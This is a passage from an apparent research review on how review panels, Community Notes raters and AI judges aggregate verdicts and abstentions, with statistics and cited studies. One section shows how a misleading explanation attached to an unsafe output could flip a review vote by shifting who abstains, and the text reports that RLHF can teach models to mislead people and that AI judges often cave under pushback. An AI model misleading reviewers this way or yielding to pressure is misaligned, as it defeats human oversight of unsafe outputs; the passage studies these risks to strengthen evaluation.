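Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and $i_u$ is the rater's own leniency. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's slant is $f_n$, so their product is large when the two match. The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings, without data on anyone's party. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting as far as possible for leniency and viewpoint. A note appears only if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

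The fitting procedure favours explanations based on viewpoint because it penalises large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_n$ (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, $\mu$ is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient, and viewpoints are fixed at +1 for one side and −1 for the other. If five raters from each side call a note helpful, it scores about 0.79 and appears. If nine raters on one side call it helpful and one on the other side calls it unhelpful, it scores about 0.29 and stays hidden, although its 90% approval would have satisfied the old rule.

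If that tenth rater abstains instead, the score is only 0.13, because a shared viewpoint could explain all nine approvals. One side can therefore hold a note back just by abstaining.

The evidence that bridging selects better notes is mixed. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that people of differing politics were more likely to find notes selected by bridging helpful than notes selected without it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Afterwards, raters divided less cleanly into two opposing groups (a measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators also scored 80 notes from each period. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but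 a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The platform was also growing and changing, so the new algorithm may not have caused all of these differences.

Bridging works less well when people mostly rate their own side's notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated notes whose true quality they had set. The algorithm hid more good notes and published more bad ones when raters preferred notes that shared their bias, and it made both errors less often when they preferred notes from the other side. Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of raters acting in bad faith could keep good notes from appearing.

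Agreement between opponents protects against errors that divide the two groups, but both groups will agree on the wrong answer if they share a false belief, as most people did about Koriat's misleading questions.

### The cost in coverage

Most Community Notes never get a verdict. Purnell (2026) counted the outcomes of 423,915 notes between September 2025 and March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a policy think tank.

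| Outcome | Notes by people | Notes by AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared under the post | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Still needed more ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Not yet scored | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Share of verdicts that were favourable | 68.5% | 88.8% |

Coverage was therefore about 13% for notes by people and 20% for notes by AI accounts. Volunteers gave 908 ratings for every human-written note that appeared and 304 for every AI-written one.

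A note may not appear because too few people rated it or because its support came from one side. Purnell separates these cases and estimates that another 7,040 AI-written notes lacked enough ratings. He projects that 6,193 more notes would appear if raters approved these as often as each account's other notes. He calls the projection conservative, but the true number could be much lower, because volunteers choose what to rate and the notes they passed over may be duller, less necessary or harder to check than the ones they rated.

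More ratings don't help when the two sides disagree. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a conservative challenger had received none of 24,000 late-counted votes, and one post drew 4.6 million views. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that people and AI accounts submitted more than 50 corrections. Many people rated them, but none reached the required agreement. The vote count was a matter of public record, so the truth did not lie somewhere between the two sides.

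In data from late 2022 to mid-2024, Chuai and colleagues found that 10% of notes appeared and that 30.2% of those later disappeared. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note went on display, and by 90% for notes that would later disappear. Ratings became more favourable among people who usually agreed with the note's writer and less favourable among those who usually disagreed. Display apparently drew in partisans on both sides who had not bothered to rate the note while it was hidden.

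Chuai and colleagues attribute many of the disappearances to these opponents, who cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. But removing critics' ratings would also raise a bad note's score, so the rerun doesn't show whether the notes that disappeared deserved to stay.

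Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest how much the missing ratings matter. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the good ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it hid more than 40% under all the conditions they tried. The two sets of simulations also differed in other ways, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

Low coverage may also reduce the supply of volunteers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a finding that first-time writers were 5% more likely to stay if their note appeared. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes that succeed has been broadly falling since May 2024.

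A developer who adopts the same rule for AI review has to decide which verdict requires both groups to agree. If both must approve an output before release, either group can block a harmless one. Requiring both to agree on a warning lets either group suppress a justified warning, which is roughly what happened in Los Angeles.

### Approval and tone

Raters judged AI-written notes more favorably than human-written ones, and the reasons they gave suggest that tone explains much of the difference. In Purnell's figures, raters marked AI notes "not helpful" 31.8% of the time and human notes 35.3% of the time, and could tick several reasons. Multiplying these rates by the share who ticked each reason shows that about 10% of all ratings on AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 11% on human notes. The gap was larger for notes called argumentative or biased, at 7% of ratings on AI notes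 and 12% on human notes.

Raters found the AI notes much less partisan than notes written by people, but only slightly more accurate. Their ratings don't establish whether the notes were accurate, and AI accounts and people may have chosen different posts. Still, a neutral tone can win approval from both sides whether or not the content is right, and a bridging rule, which favors notes that both sides approve of, would reward that tone.

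### Moving a vote without changing minds

Persuasion can change a result without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 100 reviewers see an unsafe output. If they all had to answer, 60 would call it unsafe and 40 safe. Because they can abstain, only 30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 vote, and "unsafe" wins by ten votes. The table shows how a misleading explanation attached to the output could affect the vote.

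| Effect of the explanation | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 | Unsafe |
| 11 hesitant reviewers who lean "safe" become sure | 30 | 31 | 39 | Safe |
| 11 reviewers who would vote "unsafe" become doubtful | 19 | 20 | 61 | Safe |
| 6 who lean "safe" become sure and 5 "unsafe" voters become doubtful | 25 | 26 | 49 | Safe |
| 6 "unsafe" voters change their minds | 24 | 26 | 50 | Safe |

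Getting one more reviewer to vote or abstain moves the margin by one, while getting a reviewer to switch sides moves it by two. Changing only reviewers' confidence therefore means influencing nearly twice as many people, but it may be easier because nobody has to give up an opinion. In the second, third and fourth rows, 60 of the 100 reviewers still believe the output is unsafe, so a majority would still call it unsafe if everyone had to answer.

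A developer who watched only the abstention rate would notice the cases in the second and third rows but not the one in the fourth, where the rate barely changes. Requiring a minimum turnout would help only in the third.

These examples assume that reviewers respond independently. If they all read the same explanation, it is likely to push them in the same direction, and adding reviewers won't cancel the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stressful working conditions, which might shift many paid raters' judgments at once. Averaging removes errors that scatter around the right answer, but not a lasting shift to one side. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without data, but the statistical point holds for any shared influence.

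### Defending a verdict one did not give

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback can teach a language model to mislead people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked whether reviewers would notice if someone replaced their verdict. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original 2005 experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the time when the experimenters secretly swapped their choice.

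Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After choosing the better answer in a pair, participants often had to explain their choice on a new page that showed only the chosen answer. For four of the pairs, that page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

Many of these participants defended the answer they had rejected. On a question about why Lucifer is called the "morning star", one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Explanations after an unreported swap were as long as explanations of real choices and took as much time to write. Asking reviewers to justify their verdicts is therefore a weak check on whether they hold those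 verdicts.

The 91% figure makes the result look worse than it is. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some probably noticed the swap but didn't mention it. Across the whole experiment, 40% showed some awareness. Many of the pairs may also have been close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and it is easy to lose track of a choice when neither option is clearly better. The experiment also didn't test whether the swap would change a later verdict on the same pair, although Wu cites earlier work in which swapped choices between faces influenced later choices.

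Wu then tested 15 AI judges, most of which newer models have since replaced. Each judge gave a verdict with reasons, and the next message calmly claimed it had given the opposite verdict. Nine of the judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In another test, the message described the verdict correctly but pressed the judge to reconsider. Among the 13 judges with usable results, the typical judge gave in 91.4% of the time.

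The judges did well on the first test partly because of the written reasons. When Wu had them give only a label at first, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept a false attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false attribution, apparently by rereading the two answers.

Judges were also easier to mislead when their first preference was "weak". Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, which is a more direct measure of disagreement with people than of doubt. If doubtful judges are easier to sway, letting them abstain might protect a panel, but perhaps only if they can do so before anyone argues with them, because the argument may make them sure.

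No published experiment appears to have tested this. Wu's participants had to pick one of two answers and could not abstain or give a confidence rating. The rows of the table above are therefore possibilities, and nobody has measured how often targeted persuasion produces each one when reviewers can abstain.

Wu measured the effect of wrong verdicts on training by reversing some of the human preference labels used to train reward models. When he reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward score, the models learned almost nothing. Reversing the 30% with the largest difference did far less harm. Wrong verdicts therefore do the most damage on close calls, where an unsure reviewer would be most likely to abstain. Reversing a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual accuracy test was a weak indicator of wrong verdicts.

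## Abstention in crowdsourcing and forecasting

Community Notes volunteers choose which notes to rate, so their ratings don't show how they would have rated notes assigned to them. Psychologists have compared chosen and assigned tasks using quiz questions and forecasts of political and economic events. Letting people choose made their quiz answers more accurate, but the forecasting studies found no clear gain.

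### Volunteered and assigned answers

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) describes two quiz experiments that Bennett ran with three colleagues. The first had 166 participants, recruited online. Half saw the 100 easiest questions from a pool of 144, and the other half saw the 100 hardest, so the two sets overlapped. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether the "greenhouse effect" refers to gases that trap heat or to damage to the ozone layer.

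Participants rated how difficult each question looked, in blocks of 20. In each set, 39 people then chose five questions per block to answer, while the other 44 were assigned five at random. Everyone gave 25 answers, so each question received on average about 10 answers from the choosers and 11 from the others. The second experiment used the easier set with 118 new people. It added a group who could answer as many questions as they felt they could answer well, and people in this group answered 44 on average.

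| Questions | Group | Individual answers right | Right answers per question, averaged over questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, first experiment | Assigned 25 | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| | Chose 25 | 86% | 79% | 82.5% |
| Harder, first experiment | Assigned 25 | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| | Chose 25 | 54% | 57% | 58.5% |
| Easier, second experiment | Assigned 25 | 69% | 69% | 78.5% |
| | Chose 25 | 84% | 74% | 76% |
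| | Chose any number | 83% | 76% | 82% |

On the easier questions in the first experiment, letting people choose which questions to answer raised the accuracy of individual answers by 19 points. Roughly seven of those points came from people picking easier questions. The other 12 were the gain on a typical question, and they came from selection among reviewers, because the people who answered each question were better at it. Only this 12-point gain helps a developer who needs a verdict on every case. People seemed to know their own strengths. When they found a question easier than other participants did, they chose it 38% of the time, against 25% by chance.

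The benefit for majority decisions is less certain. In the second experiment, majority answers from the group that chose 25 questions were slightly less accurate than those from the assigned group. Majority answers from the group with free choice were more accurate, but that group also gave about 16 answers per question, compared with 11 in the assigned group. Bennett points out that a majority answer is either right or wrong, so 100 questions are too few to detect a modest gain. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the uncertainty still matters for review panels because they usually act on the majority decision.

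In both experiments, choice also left seven of the 100 questions with no answer from anyone in the group that chose 25 of the easier questions. The table counts each of the seven as half right, the expected score from a coin toss. If they count as wrong, the choosers' majority in the first experiment still scores higher, by 79% to 73%.

### How knowledge leads people to opt in

Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers (2017), in *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control*, explain the quiz results with a model in which one hidden belief drives both the decision to answer and the accuracy of the answer. Each person either believes they know the answer to a question ($\delta_{ij}=1$) or doesn't ($\delta_{ij}=0$). The chance that person $i$ believes this about question $j$ rises with the person's self-perceived skill $\theta_i$ and the question's familiarity $\eta_j$:

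$$P(\delta_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+\eta_j)}}.$$

People choose questions with probability proportional to $\delta_{ij}+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ allows for some random choices. Their answers are right with probability $\rho_j$ if they believe they know the answer and $\lambda_j$ otherwise.

Suppose that 30% of people believe they know the answer to a question and are right 80% of the time, while the rest are right 40% of the time. If a random sample answers, 52% of the answers are right. If people volunteer instead, with $\kappa = 0.1$, believers are about 11 times as likely as others to choose the question. They then make up about 83% of the volunteers, and 73% of the volunteered answers are right.

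The model also allows for questions on which the believers do worse. If they are right 30% of the time and the others 50%, assigned answers are right 44% of the time and volunteered ones only about a third of the time. Koriat's misleading items are like this, but most general-knowledge questions aren't. Their answers already exist, and many people have learned them and can search their memory before deciding whether to answer.

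When Bennett and colleagues fitted the model to the easier questions, it estimated nearly the same skill for the choosers and the others. An analyst who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the choosers knew more. The skipped answers are missing not at random, so a fair comparison has to account for why people skipped them. However, the model predicted 79% accuracy for the choosers, well below the actual 86%.

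In simulations where questions varied more in difficulty, volunteered answers were more accurate but majority decisions were worse, because everyone avoided the same hard questions. Bennett and colleagues also tried a hybrid crowd, which combined the volunteers' answers with one assigned answer for each question nobody had chosen, and it performed well across the whole set. A developer could similarly let reviewers choose most of their cases and assign someone to the ones they all skip.

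### Choosing what to forecast

Forecasters cannot recall the answer to a question from memory. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, argue that they have to know what they are good at predicting or researching, which may be harder than knowing whether they remember a fact. The researchers ran two studies with inexperienced forecasters recruited online, each of whom answered three of 25 questions on topics such as the price of gold and civilian deaths in Syria.

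In the first study, 307 people ranked the questions by how much they wanted to forecast them. Everyone then received their own top three, but the researchers told one group that the selection was random. The two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. This design tests whether the feeling of having a choice affects motivation or effort. It can't show whether people pick questions they are good at, because both groups got the questions they wanted.

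The second study, with 270 people, varied how much choice participants had. They picked three questions to forecast from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with a menu of three had no choice. Average self-rated knowledge rose from 1.55 with the smallest menu to 2.12 with the largest, apparently because people used the larger menus to find topics they felt they knew more about. Accuracy did not differ detectably between menu sizes, and confidence hardly changed.

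The study was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. With about 54 people per menu size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.54 standard deviations between the smallest and largest menus. A 19-point gain like the one in Bennett's quiz would be about 0.8 standard deviations if each person gave three right-or-wrong answers, so the study would almost certainly have detected it, but it could easily have missed a gain half that size.

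A gain too small to detect in individual scores can still make a crowd's majority vote noticeably more accurate. If each of 51 independent voters improves from 55% to 58% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from about 76% to 88%. Widmer and colleagues measured only individual accuracy. People with different menus also forecast different questions, so differences in difficulty may have hidden an effect. The participants, who took part in a single session of about an hour, may also have known too little about any of the topics for choice to help.

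Bennett also worked on a much larger test, a forecasting tournament in which his team had 600 paid forecasters each week. For seven weeks the forecasters chose questions freely, and 54% of their forecasts went to a quarter of the questions. Some questions had as few as five forecasts after a week. The team then restricted new choices to the ten questions with the fewest forecasters.

Before the change, the team's average error score was 0.389, against 0.349 for a control group. Afterwards it was 0.319, against 0.345. Restricting choice may have helped, but results varied so much between questions that even after nine months and hundreds of questions, the statistical test supported neither a real improvement nor chance.

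The number of questions people choose to answer may itself be informative. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions to forecast than bad ones. A statistical model estimated ability better when it included these choices than when it used the forecasts alone. Among these forecasters, the covariance between voting and accuracy is therefore positive, as the case for abstention requires. But frequent voting isn't a sign of quality everywhere, since the most active raters on Community Notes are also the most partisan.

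### Finding people who know when to abstain

If the benefit of choice depends on people knowing their own limits, a developer could try to measure that ability. To measure it, Bennett added six impossible questions to a quiz of 94 real ones. One asked for the most prominent symptom of "Seradot's disease", which doesn't exist. Participants could skip any question, but they skipped only 43% of the impossible ones in a first experiment with 35 people and 26% in a second with 32.

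People who skipped more of the impossible questions were more accurate on the real ones. In the first experiment, keeping only the seven people who skipped all six raised the share of right answers from 73% to 81%. However, about a third of randomly chosen sets of six real questions filtered people at least as well. In the second experiment, the impossible questions worked better than nearly all such sets, but only two people passed. Developers could screen reviewers in the same way, using a few outputs that nobody could judge from the information supplied, if they have enough reviewers to exclude most of them.

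Another approach is to keep every vote and give hesitant ones less weight. Nili Ahmadabadi, Haghifam and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of crowdsourcing platforms based on users' confidence judgments*, compared plain majority voting with a system that multiplies each vote by the voter's confidence, from 1 to 5. They simulated 100,000 populations with different mixes of accuracy and self-knowledge. Without screening, confidence weighting outperformed majority voting in 52% of them. It did better after they removed simulated people who were confident when wrong and hesitant when right.

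They then asked 86 people to guess the gender of 100 Twitter users from three tweets each, and used a separate memory test to measure how well each person's confidence tracked accuracy. With moderate screening on that test, which left between 5 and 31 people on average, confidence weighting reduced the error rate by one to two points. A stricter screen left about four people, and errors mostly rose.

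The reported error rate of 38.5% for plain voting, against 32.0% for weighted voting with almost no screening, is probably a misprint, because removing two or three of the 52 people in each sample reportedly cuts it to 32.5%. The significance tests also treat 100 overlapping samples of the same participants as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

### How label-combining methods treat skipped items

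When several reviewers judge the same items, a developer can do better than a majority vote by estimating how reliable each reviewer is. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) traces the standard approach to a model that Dawid and Skene published in the late 1970s. In this model, each item has an unknown true label, and each reviewer has a table of probabilities, such as the chance of answering "safe" when the output is unsafe. A program estimates the labels and the tables together.

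Versions of this model often ignore skipped items. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) uses zero for a missing label and assumes that chance determines which reviewers label which items. A skip then has no effect on the estimated label.

Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, include skipping in the model, but they assume that it doesn't depend on the true answer. Suppose reviewer $i$ skips with probability $s_i$ and is otherwise right with probability $r_i$. If safe and unsafe outputs are equally common, the odds that an output is unsafe are

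$$\prod_{\text{voted unsafe}} \frac{(1-s_i)\,r_i}{(1-s_i)(1-r_i)} \;\times \prod_{\text{voted safe}} \frac{(1-s_i)(1-r_i)}{(1-s_i)\,r_i} \;\times \prod_{\text{skipped}} \frac{s_i}{s_i}.$$

The skipping probabilities all cancel, so each vote has a weight of $\log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$ and each skip has a weight of zero.

If skipping depends on the true answer, ignoring skips can reverse the result. Suppose reviewers skip 60% of unsafe outputs, because the danger is well hidden, and 20% of safe ones. When they answer, they are right 80% of the time. Five reviewers see an output; one votes "safe" and four skip it. A method that ignores skips uses only the one vote and puts the chance that the output is safe at 80%.

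But a reviewer votes "safe" on 64% of safe outputs (0.8 × 0.8) and only 8% of unsafe ones (0.4 × 0.2), so a "safe" vote is 8 times as likely if the output is safe. A skip is 3 times as likely if the output is unsafe, and four skips are 81 times as likely. The chance that the output is safe is therefore 8 in 89, or 9%.

*Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) comes close to modelling this. It combines labels from automatic rules, many of which can give only one label. For example, a rule might mark a text as unsafe if it contains a certain phrase and otherwise abstain, so an abstention is weak evidence that the text is safe. The method treats abstention as a possible output and estimates each rule's accuracy separately for each true label. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points over methods that used a single accuracy per rule, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect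 of modelling abstention.

A reviewer's skips may also be evidence of how accurate their other votes are. Because each worker's accuracy is usually unknown, Li and colleagues propose weighting a worker's answers by $\mu^{-n}$, where $\mu$ is the crowd's average accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions the worker answered. If $\mu$ is 0.8, a worker who answers all three parts of a task gets a weight of 1.95, compared with 1.25 for one who answers a single part. They justify this by assuming that honest workers answer only when they are more likely to be right than wrong, so those who answer more are probably more accurate.

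"Greedy" workers who guess at everything, perhaps because the pay depends on volume, would then get the highest weight. When Li and colleagues estimate that there are many greedy workers, they discard everyone who answers every question. Otherwise, they keep them. Discarding them also removes honest experts who knew all the answers. Neither option deals with reviewers who are sincerely misled. In the earlier example of nine reviewers, the three misled ones voted three times as often as the careful ones, and the weighting would tend to make each of their votes count more as well.

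Modelling why people skip items doesn't always help. Two papers tested it in active learning, where a program chooses which items to send to a labeller. In *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017), the labeller skipped texts unrelated to the task, and learning this pattern consistently worked better than ignoring it once more than 40% of the items were unrelated. In *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), the labeller skipped the easiest items, and learning the pattern did more harm than good.

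*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) reports that letting automatic rules abstain when uncertain improved label quality on every dataset tested, while every item still received a label.

### Ties and "unsure" in preference data

The same choices arise when developers train a reward model on comparisons between two answers. The usual model gives each answer a score and sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

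$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This formula does not account for ties. A developer can drop them, count each as half a vote for each side, or extend the model. One common extension replaces $r_A-r_B$ with $r_A-r_B-c$ and $r_B-r_A$ with $r_B-r_A-c$, where $c$ is the smallest advantage a typical rater notices. The table shows the score gap $r_A-r_B$ that each approach gives for three invented sets of 100 votes, with $c$ fitted separately to each set.

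| Votes for A, B and a tie | Ties dropped | Half a vote each | Ties modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | 2.08 | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 30, 20, 50 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the gap most, in relative terms, when the answers are close. In the last row, where half the raters saw no difference, dropping ties makes the gap about 50% larger than modelling them does. If those raters were forced to choose and picked at random, the result would on average be the same as splitting the ties. Many datasets have only one rater per pair, so dropping a tie removes the whole pair, and the reward model is trained on fewer close comparisons.

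WebDevJudge and Lee's analysis showed that dropping ties also makes AI judges look better and widens the measured gap between models. The evidence on training is more indirect because Wu's experiment didn't add or remove ties. Reversed labels did damage on close pairs, which suggests that forcing a choice on those pairs is risky.

Splitting an "unsure" reply equally between the answers would be a mistake, because being unsure is different from judging them tied. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest handling replies according to why they are unreliable. They would exclude or down-weight a reply with no preference behind it, cautiously interpret a preference the rater made up on the spot, and correct the form if raters misunderstood it.

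To see how common each type is, they examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. If they are right, discarding every unstable reply would lose some useful information in about a third of the cases.

Less consistent raters tended to see less harm. If they are also the ones who would press an "unsure" button, adding one would make the remaining ratings stricter. Recruiting different raters probably wouldn't avoid this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

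## Panels of AI judges that can abstain

Paid raters decide for themselves when to skip an item, but with AI judges the developer usually decides, by writing a rule that accepts some verdicts and discards the rest. The judges often have to answer every case, so it matters whether a study let individual judges abstain or only withheld the panel's result.

### Thresholds, vote margins and chains

The simplest rule accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence passes a threshold. A panel can instead use its vote margin, which is the winner's lead as a share of the votes. If 20 votes split 16 to 4, the margin is 0.6. If a panel requires a margin of 1, it answers only when it is unanimous.

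A chain starts with a cheap judge, which passes the cases it is unsure about to a stronger one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses this design to compare pairs of answers. According to Badshah and colleagues, the method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people among the verdicts it accepts.

As the covariance identity implies, these rules raise accuracy only if right verdicts pass more often than wrong ones. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, tested a minimum vote share on repeated attempts by one model at the same problem. On a set of school mathematics problems, a plain majority vote was right 82.3% of the time. Giving better-reasoned attempts more weight raised this to 87.4%, and abstaining on fewer than 5% of the problems raised it to 90.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weighting, which did not reduce coverage.

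### How calibration data limit the error rate

A developer can choose a threshold by trial and error, but the error rate on the test cases may be low by luck. Badshah and colleagues allow for this. They collect calibration cases with known answers and count how many verdicts a candidate threshold accepts, $m$, and how many of those are wrong, $w$. They then calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the error rate $\bar{r}$ at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

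$$\sum_{k=0}^{w} \binom{m}{k}\, \bar{r}^{\,k} (1-\bar{r})^{m-k} = 0.05.$$

The program picks the loosest threshold for which this limit, and the limit for every stricter threshold, stays within the target.

Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 calibration verdicts, 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9.5%, so the threshold passes. If it accepts only 50 verdicts and 3 are wrong, the observed rate is again 6%, but the limit is 14.8% and the threshold fails. Even a judge that makes no errors needs at least 29 accepted calibration verdicts to meet a 10% target and 59 to meet a 5% target.

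The calculation doesn't assume that the judge's confidence is informative. If it isn't, the judge has to abstain more and may not be able to answer anything. In the experiments, a mid-sized judge with access to web search could answer 78% of a set of trivia questions at a 10% target and 98% at a 15% target. On a harder set, it could answer 5% at the 10% target and 56% at the 15% target.

Badshah and colleagues' judge, which searches the web when it is unsure, is a chain of two steps, each with its own threshold. The program counts the accepted verdicts and errors of both steps together, so the guarantee applies only to the combined error rate. One step's error rate could exceed the target if the other's was low enough. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

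The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program tries many pairs and keeps the one with the most coverage. Trying many pairs makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so Badshah and colleagues also give a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. Even with the ordinary version, average error stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

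### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee about a judge's errors can mean several different things. Suppose a judge answers 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. Badshah and colleagues control the error rate among the cases answered, which is 10% here. Gu and colleagues divide the errors by all the cases, which gives 4%. A judge can lower this second rate by answering fewer cases, even if its answers don't get better.

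*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, that a list of possible answers will contain the right one at least 95% of the time. Three AI models debate a ten-option exam question over four rounds, and each gives a probability for every option. A program averages the probabilities and lists the options above a cutoff, which it sets using calibration questions to meet the guarantee. If the list has only one option, the system acts on it. Otherwise it passes the question to a person.

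This guarantee does not directly cover the answers the system acts on. On law questions, the lists after the last round contained the right answer 96.4% of the time, but they held almost seven of the ten options on average. The system could settle only 6.2% of these questions on its own. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen beforehand, and Wang, Xie and colleagues do not extend it to a system that stops as soon as one option is left.

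The lists did help identify many mistaken agreements. Of 1,963 questions on which the models first disagreed, 469 ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Counting the questions on which they agreed from the start, the models gave 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones. More than one option remained on the list for 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Sending those cases to a person would reduce the error rate from 14.6% among all unanimous answers to 4.3% among those left, but the person would have to review about 1,100 correct answers.

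These averages hide large differences between subjects. In mathematics, the lists flagged only 4 of 35 unanimous wrong answers. In law, they flagged 158 of 162, but also 330 of the 344 unanimous right answers. A simple cutoff on the highest average probability did about as well overall, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate method also provides the guarantee and a shortlist for the human reviewer, but it is not clearly better at spotting errors.

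A guarantee on the average error rate can also hide a group of cases with a high error rate, as Salem and colleagues found when they changed the mix of easy and hard questions. If 90% of accepted cases have a 2% error rate and the other 10% have a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, within a 5% target. A reviewer can't tell from the guarantee which group a particular case belongs to.

All the proofs assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by repeating their web searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but error rates stayed within the targets, and coverage moved by no more than six percentage points. The questions and the answers under review stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how the thresholds would perform on a new kind of output or one designed to fool the judge.

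### Correlated errors

A panel's vote margin is a useful measure of confidence only if the judges make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, model how shared mistakes affect a majority vote. They measure the correlation between the judges' errors, $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together.

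In their model, each case has its own probability $q$ of receiving a right vote from any given judge. Across cases, $q$ follows a Beta distribution around the judges' average accuracy $p$:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

The $K$ judges then vote independently with that probability. If $\rho$ is small, $q$ is close to $p$ in every case, and the errors tend to cancel out. If $\rho$ is near 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the judges are right about some cases and nearly all are wrong about others. Averaging over the possible values of $q$ gives what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The probability that the majority is right is

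$$\sum_{k > K/2} \binom{K}{k} \frac{B\big(k+ps,\ K-k+(1-p)s\big)}{B\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function.

A related formula gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

This number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however large the panel is. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The table applies both formulas to nine judges who are each right 70% of the time.

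| Error correlation $\rho$ | Effective votes | Majority is right | Panel is unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 4% | 99.95% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% | 19% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 72% | 46% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 70% | 89% | 72% |

If a developer required unanimity, the independent panel would answer only 4% of cases, but the developer could trust those answers almost completely. The panel with a correlation of 0.9 would answer 89% of cases and be hardly more accurate than a single judge. High coverage under a strict voting rule can therefore be a warning sign that the judges are highly correlated.

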